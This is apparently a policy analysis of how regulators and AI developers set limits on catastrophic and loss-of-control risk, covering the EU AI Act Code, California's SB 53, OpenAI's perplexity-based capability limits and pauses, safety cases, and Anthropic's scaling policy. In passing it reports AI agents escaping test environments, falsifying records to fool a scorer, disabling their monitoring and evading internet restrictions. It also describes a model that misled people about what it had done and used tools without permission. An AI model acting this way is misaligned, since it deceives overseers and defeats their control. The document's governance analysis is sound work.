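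The company also has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. The judgement must include a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities, the model improves later, or somebody gets around the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's copy contains no maximum probability of catastrophe or number of deaths.

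Suppose a developer sets its tier for loss of control at a model that, when told to try, can switch off its own monitoring unnoticed in 10% of attempts. In tests, the new model succeeds in 6%, which is below the tier. But the success rates of the developer's last two models almost doubled after release, once users found better ways to instruct them. Allowing for a similar increase puts the new model at almost 12%, which is above the tier.

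The developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. In the example, it would have to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards (such as a log the model cannot access) and repeat the whole assessment. When it releases the model, it sends the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

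This procedure is more demanding than the Seoul promise, but it is weakest for models that a company never releases. Signatories must run lighter checks throughout development, but they have to do the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and again when something undermines the earlier justification. A company could therefore use an unreleased model for months to build its successor without ever fully assessing it.

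After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on what happened.

| The model's involvement led to | First report due after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

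The time limit starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the Hugging Face attack, the week before OpenAI linked the breach to its agents would not have counted. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, although it would still have to answer for its other duties under the chapter.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign, but it still has to obey the AI Act and can show in some other way that it does.

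The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The German news agency dpa reports in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that a company with inadequate safety measures can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

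So far the AI Office has mainly asked for information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself.

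In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

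By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. In the article, a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet ruled in public on whether any company's idea of acceptable risk is good enough.

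It may not have the power to do so in these cases, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that break out of a testing environment. According to Constantin, some lawyers told reporters that it does not. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument fits the Code, under which signatories assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law it is based on. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate the products of AI research far more easily than the research itself.

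### Should developers set their own limit?

The best argument for the Code's approach is that nobody knows enough to write a single limit into law. Developers know their models far better than any official, and testing methods change every few months. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective ways to understand these risks "remains an evolving challenge". A tier fixed by law in 2025 might already be based on the wrong ability. The Code requires a company to put its reasons in writing, show the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and, in many cases, let outside evaluators test the model. A regulator can then compare companies' reasons and reject bad ones.

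However, a developer that sets its own limit on acceptable risk also profits from staying within it. Competitors also put pressure on developers to relax that limit. Virkkunen told dpa there was a clear danger that companies in a hard global race would release products without enough testing. She suspected that some warnings about human extinction were marketing, and said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

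Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies report. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

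In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 in total.

The argument from expertise is convincing about how to measure a risk, but much less so about how much risk the public should bear. Technical knowledge of a reactor gives an engineer no special authority to decide how many deaths among its neighbours are acceptable, which is why the regulator sets the limit for nuclear power and the operator provides the evidence. The EU could likewise set a common limit for the harm and let each company choose how to show that it complies. It could also establish a common limit case by case, if the AI Office started to reject acceptance criteria that it found too lax.

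### California's threshold

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold for the size of harm. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk, in the text that the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

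1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third clause covers loss of control. It applies to the user's control as well as the developer's, so an agent that escaped the control of a bank that had licensed it would meet the clause even if the developer could still shut it down. The clause applies whether or not people can regain control. But the law also requires the deaths, injuries or damage, and these must arise from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up slowly, as in gradual disempowerment. The law also excludes some other risks, including those from lawful activity of the federal government.

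The threshold defines how bad an outcome must be, but not how probable it must be for the risk to count as "material". A company that puts the chance of a billion-dollar disaster at 1 in 10,000 cannot tell from the definition whether it has a catastrophic risk to manage. Unlike the Code, the definition also contains no rule about when to stop.

Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state:

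- someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A single injury is enough in the third case, so the threshold for reporting a loss of control is far lower than the threshold for a catastrophic risk. But the law's definitions do not include "loss of control", so companies and courts have to choose among the competing meanings.

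Only the fourth case can give a warning before anyone is hurt. It does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to bring it out. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the fourth case would be to apply. As far as is known, nobody was injured, which rules out the first and third cases. Some agents falsified records, and the exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. But the falsification was aimed at an automated scorer, and a court would have to decide whether a scorer counts as the developer's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI's later finding that agents inside the company could disable monitoring comes closer to the wording. Even then, the state would have to show that the agents had used deception and that the chance of a catastrophe had risen.

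### A limit without a failure rate

California could complete its definition by adding a probability, and the EU could do the same for its tiers. The hard part would be showing that any model met that probability.

The one-in-a-billion figure for airliners is too low to prove by flying them. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, the data are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n per hour. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a single aircraft would have to fly for about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure.

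Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts. Three independent backup systems that each fail once in a thousand hours will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The method works because people have measured how often pumps and sensors fail. Frontier AI has no comparable failure rates for its parts, and safeguards that are themselves AI models may not fail independently.

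The only remaining evidence is the record of whole systems, which is short. Suppose 50 frontier models have each run for two years without a catastrophic loss of control. Those 100 model-years would rule out only a risk above about 3% per model per year. Supporting the British limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the next model will resemble the previous ones, and Christiano warns that it will not.

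Small failures are more common, and could in principle be used to estimate the risk of large ones. If the 80 or so cases that OpenAI has reported were a typical year's total, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be roughly 80 times the chance that one such incident escalates that far. That risk would be 0.008%, just under the British limit, if the chance were one in a million, and about 8% if it were one in a thousand. There are no data for choosing between these estimates, because no incident has ever escalated into a catastrophe.

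Expert forecasts have the same problem. The British limit is clear enough, but whether AI development meets it depends on which expert the regulator asks. If everyone dies, each person's risk of death equals the probability of the event, so the limit can be applied directly. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit. Christiano's figure of about 10% for a takeover within a year would exceed the limit by a factor of 100 even if a takeover killed only one person in ten.

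This is a good reason for the Code to rely on capability tiers, since a developer can at least test what a model is able to do. But a tier only shows whether a catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. Estimating the likelihood from the tier takes judgement, and a rating of "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

When the evidence does not show whether a risk is acceptable, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A project can continue if a regulator must prove that the risk is too high before stopping it, and cannot if the developer must prove that the risk is low enough. The Code formally puts the burden on the developer, which may proceed only once the risk has been found acceptable, but the developer makes that finding itself.

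## OpenAI: limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI came close to declaring an absolute limit, under which no risk of losing control of advanced AI would be acceptable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future by building it. They think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

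They also propose two principles for standards that all developers would share:

1. There should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. These can loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow.
2. Before a developer goes past each successive capability threshold, it should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient.

The first principle would apply even if researchers solved alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that people might still be unable to control a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Suppose an AI designs a national power grid and no engineer can follow the design. The engineers can still reject it, but they can't tell whether it is good, so their power to approve or reject it gives them little control over the quality of what gets built.

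Altman and Brockman do not define surrendering control. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, they strongly reject a gradual handover to AI, and Altman wants companies to guard against intentional transfers of control as well as accidental ones. The commitment therefore seems to cover cases where people give up control willingly, which several definitions in use leave out. In a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

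### From a preference to a limit

Read literally, the commitment concerns a choice between two certain outcomes, no superintelligence or superintelligence without human control. Few people would choose the second. In practice, a developer must decide whether to build a system that will probably stay under control but might not.

Suppose a developer values controlled superintelligence at B, values never building it at zero, and counts losing control as a loss of L. If the probability of losing control is p, the expected value of building is

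(1 − p)B − pL

which is positive whenever p is below B / (B + L). A developer who thinks losing control would be 99 times as bad as success would be good should build if the risk is below 1%. One who thinks it would be 999,999 times as bad should build if the risk is below one in a million. Both could sign OpenAI's commitment in good faith. Only a developer who believes that no benefit could ever make up for the loss arrives at a limit of zero.

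One reason to believe this is that the loss of control would be permanent, whereas a developer that waits too long can still build the system later. OpenAI already gives weight to permanence in its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A danger gets the closest tracking only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Permanence makes L much larger and delay much more attractive than a gamble, but it does not by itself require a limit of zero.

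Another reason is that the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. A patient may accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery because the patient also gets the benefit and can refuse. Nobody can refuse the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. But societies could not have cars or chemical plants if every person had to consent to the risk, so they decide through laws and regulators which risks to allow. The lack of consent is therefore a stronger argument against letting a company choose the limit than for any particular limit. OpenAI partly accepts this. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company said it wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

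### Small risks over fifty releases

A risk that looks acceptable for one release may not be acceptable over fifty. If each release carries an independent probability p of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The probabilities per release in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the risk accumulates.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 50 releases | After 200 releases |
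|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

Fifty releases is not many for a whole industry. If five companies each release ten models, each with a 0.1% risk, each company adds about 1% to the total and may consider that tolerable, while the public faces about 5%. Counting releases also leaves out models that companies use only internally.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the risk per release stays the same. If it started at 1% and halved with every release, the total would never exceed 2%. Christiano expects it to rise, since he thinks more capable systems are more dangerous. The second is that the risks of different releases are independent. If the whole 1% comes from the possibility that one training method has a fatal flaw, and any such flaw would show up in the first release, then fifty releases are no more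 dangerous than one. Accumulation is therefore a good argument for requiring evidence that the risk is falling before each step, as in OpenAI's second principle, but a much weaker argument for a permanent ban.

### What a limit would cost

Ruling out a harm completely means giving up the benefits that came with the risk. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the upside of AGI was so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. The new statement is about superintelligence, and makes forgoing it permanently the fallback if control proves impossible.

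The benefits of superintelligence are a strong argument against never building it but a weak one against delaying it, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose controlled superintelligence could prevent one in ten of these deaths, so that each year of delay meant 6 million preventable deaths. If losing control would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of losing control by more than 0.075 percentage points. A century without superintelligence would mean 600 million preventable deaths, the same expected loss as a 7.5% chance of extinction. Both arguments would be weaker if less capable AI could provide most of the same cures, and the calculation ignores everyone not yet born.

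A limit of zero also has a logical problem. If no benefit can outweigh a harm, then even a tiny probability of that harm is enough to rule out an action. Ordinary software might conceivably contribute to a future loss of control, and so might a decision not to build, if a less careful developer then built the system first. The rule could therefore forbid every option and give no guidance. In a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for someone's wallet, and the reward is so large that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

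Ignoring probabilities below some level would fix this, but then the limit would no longer be zero and somebody would have to choose the level. The objection defeats a strictly absolute rule, but it does little to weaken the case for caution about superintelligence, because forecasters' probabilities are not tiny. Even the median superforecaster's figure for extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is roughly 50 times the level Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable. A workable version of OpenAI's commitment would set a very low limit on risk and put the burden of proof on the developer.

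### How perplexity works

A limit on capability needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually follow. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came in position i,

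log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The natural logarithms add up to −4.16, so the log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.83. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

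OpenAI tests its models on its internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. Pachocki gave these log-perplexities. The perplexities follow from them if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What he associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
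| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that new abilities mostly emerge from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict its data, and that later training brings them out. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of advances in pre-training like the one it produced in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning.

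### Would it work as a yardstick?

The main advantage of perplexity is that nobody has to know in advance which dangerous ability to test for. Benchmarks also become less useful over time because most models eventually get nearly full marks, whereas researchers have used perplexity since the early language models. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a limit based on it would be harder to evade through efficiency gains than a limit on computing power.

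The largest weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity does not measure gains from reasoning and other work after pre-training. Those gains account for most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the two models have similar scores in OpenAI's own results. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem, and Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity only alongside other evaluations.

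Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "perplexity" a probability of 1/16. If one treats it as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which corrects for this. Both models needed four bits for the word's ten letters, or 0.4 bits per byte.

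OpenAI calculates its scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site citing TechCrunch. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord fears the shape of the published curve is partly an artefact of measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

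Equal drops in perplexity may also bring unequal gains in ability. Text is never fully predictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of a model's avoidable uncertainty, and a further drop of only 0.05 would remove half of the rest. Pachocki expects smaller drops near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so a limit set there would have to be very precise.

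A binding limit could also distort developers' incentives. They now try to get the lowest perplexity they can, but under a limit a company could benefit from a higher score. It might get one by training on data unlike the test text or by putting more of its effort into later training. OpenAI also wants limits relative to people, but perplexity compares models only with one another. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says much the same about past models.

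Perplexity is useful for tracking one company's progress in pre-training, and could be a warning that a new model is likely to have unfamiliar abilities. It cannot show whether those abilities are dangerous or whether people can control them. OpenAI turns to monitorability to assess this, and wants to make it the test for passing the first threshold.

Monitorability is a sensible first requirement, because a company can't correct behaviour it doesn't notice. OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and Brockman told reporters that more of the models' computation may happen without appearing in their written reasoning. But monitoring provides only oversight, and people still have to act on what they see. In the Hugging Face attack, people had warnings weeks earlier and did not act on them.

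### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI had a rule for halting development well before its statement. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It applies to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI lists loss of control as a possible result of self-improvement, because capabilities might increase faster than people could find and manage new risks, but does not track it as a separate danger.

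| Level | Threshold for self-improvement | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

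OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. At the Critical level, a step of that size would take about four weeks.

OpenAI puts several related abilities in a less strict group called "research categories", including replicating and resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining safeguards. It studies these further, and some can trigger extra requirements. For instance, if a model has a High or Critical ability in a tracked category, the argument that its safeguards are adequate must remain valid despite any tendency the model has to undermine them.

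The online essay *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that the Critical threshold comes far too late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years' worth of progress before the halt begins, which the essay rounds up to three. METR's later findings at Anthropic strengthen the objection. The 1.9-fold speed-up there surprised even close observers but would be well below OpenAI's threshold. The comparison is imprecise because METR measured against the pace before October 2025, while OpenAI uses 2024.

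The essay also argues that the threshold is almost impossible to measure. OpenAI does not precisely define a generation, say how many months "several" means, or name a test for a superhuman research scientist. Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain by a factor of about three. The essay proposes halting instead when AI can complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold is easier to check, but it requires two-month tasks that evaluators can mark reliably. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its published safety report on that model, named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

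In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This exception is hard to reconcile with a promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders control, because such a promise should hold whatever competitors do.

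In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the old document no longer fits the systems it builds. The new version is meant to cover training as well as deployment, and to take account of the environments where models operate.

### The pauses of August and September

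OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 7 August it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level, at which a model can attack well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI then suspended any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Three more interruptions followed.

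| Announced in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new rules | Possible Critical cyber ability | Other work on Astra |
| 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Astra and the Hugging Face attack | Smaller training runs and tests |
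| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Work on less capable models |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping its instructions | Plans to train the same base model further |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes considerable expense and delay from these pauses, and Brockman said that OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. A new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert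 is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff follow this procedure, a warning like those of May and June should lead to a halt within about an hour. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, in Pachocki's account, it had underestimated the model.

The pauses are still weak evidence that OpenAI would give up superintelligence. All of them were partial, and some of the work resumed within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September, and the company released the model that month with additional safeguards. Its rules allowed this because they require a halt only until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it can end the halt on its own. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the AI safety group Palisade Research, thought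 OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner, right after the Hugging Face attack, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI withholding a finished model because of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and credits OpenAI for the decision and for announcing it openly.

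But a model that misleads its users is also a bad product, and Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business. The cancellation is therefore not evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted and only its safety staff feared. By late November, OpenAI had published perplexity scores for GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model that did even better.

### Safety cases

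At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a developer would need evidence that training does not reward misbehaviour, that the model cannot escape, and that people would notice if it tried.

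A developer checks training tasks for loopholes and penalises models that exploit them, so that training does not reward misbehaviour. It also tracks how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and blocks further progress if that rate exceeds a set level. It has advanced versions of the model attack the sandbox that contains it, then closes the gaps they find. It keeps records that nobody can alter and uses a live alarm that can stop training automatically to catch misbehaviour. The programs that grade a model's work should not have access to its written reasoning, because a model penalised for revealing a bad intention might learn to leave it out.

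A complete argument of this kind would be the proof of safeguards that Altman and Brockman want before each step, but OpenAI does not claim to have one yet. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Earlier that month, Altman had told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. OpenAI's own training does not meet this standard if a strong case must be as strong as those in aviation.

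By 18 November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that a model is aligned. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. This sequence is a clear improvement on conditions that apply only to release, because it also covers internal use.

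The reviewers, however, all belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and the board committee that Christiano joined supervises the process. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the company denied this and said that the leaders for each kind of risk all report to Jain.

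### No number, enforcer or timetable

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also do not say who would check that developers respect it or what would happen to a developer that did not. Pachocki proposes no limit or date in his essay either. OpenAI's older charter was more specific about when a commitment would take effect. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

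One possible enforcer is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Mowshowitz welcomes the plan, but a body run by developers would need outside powers to punish a member. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports pacing development through both joint action by companies and government intervention, and promises concrete proposals "soon".

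Microsoft was the first to respond to Pachocki's essay. Suleyman supported it and published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the MAI-2 Base model, measured on OpenAI's test data split into tokens the same way. He said this was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. So at least one direct comparison between companies is possible, though it required OpenAI's permission to use private data.

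Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. He thinks Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait, because it recently sold shares to the public and is in a "quiet period", which restricts what it can say, until 14 December. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

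The lack of a timetable may matter most. OpenAI expects the next major change in abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. The model that made the breakthroughs in mathematics was at about 0.76, which is about 0.06 from the upper end of that range. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was larger. OpenAI's scores have also been improving unusually fast in 2026. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses one.

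## Anthropic: when it would pause and when it would not

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. In 2023 it promised to stop work if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it gave up that promise and kept a narrower one that depends on what its competitors do. On 30 November, the day of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

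### The promise before 2026

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before Anthropic rewrote it, describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". These measures came in groups called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that under this system Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place first.

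The policy's treatment of dangerous autonomy changed several times, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Ability that mattered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Copying itself and adapting without human help | Stricter safeguards, automatically |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same, now only a "checkpoint" | More testing, faster preparation of safeguards |
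| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | Stricter safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Separate safeguards for each |
| 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | Replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | A strong argument for safety, with delay only under certain conditions |

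Anthropic downgraded self-copying because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It added AI research because capabilities might start to improve faster than anyone could evaluate them.

By early 2026 the research threshold was close. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its update page that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate entry-level AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and the judgement had become more subjective than the company would like. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and show how it had reduced them. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. The new policy took effect two weeks after the February update.

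### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which developers acting separately get a worse result than they could reach together. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

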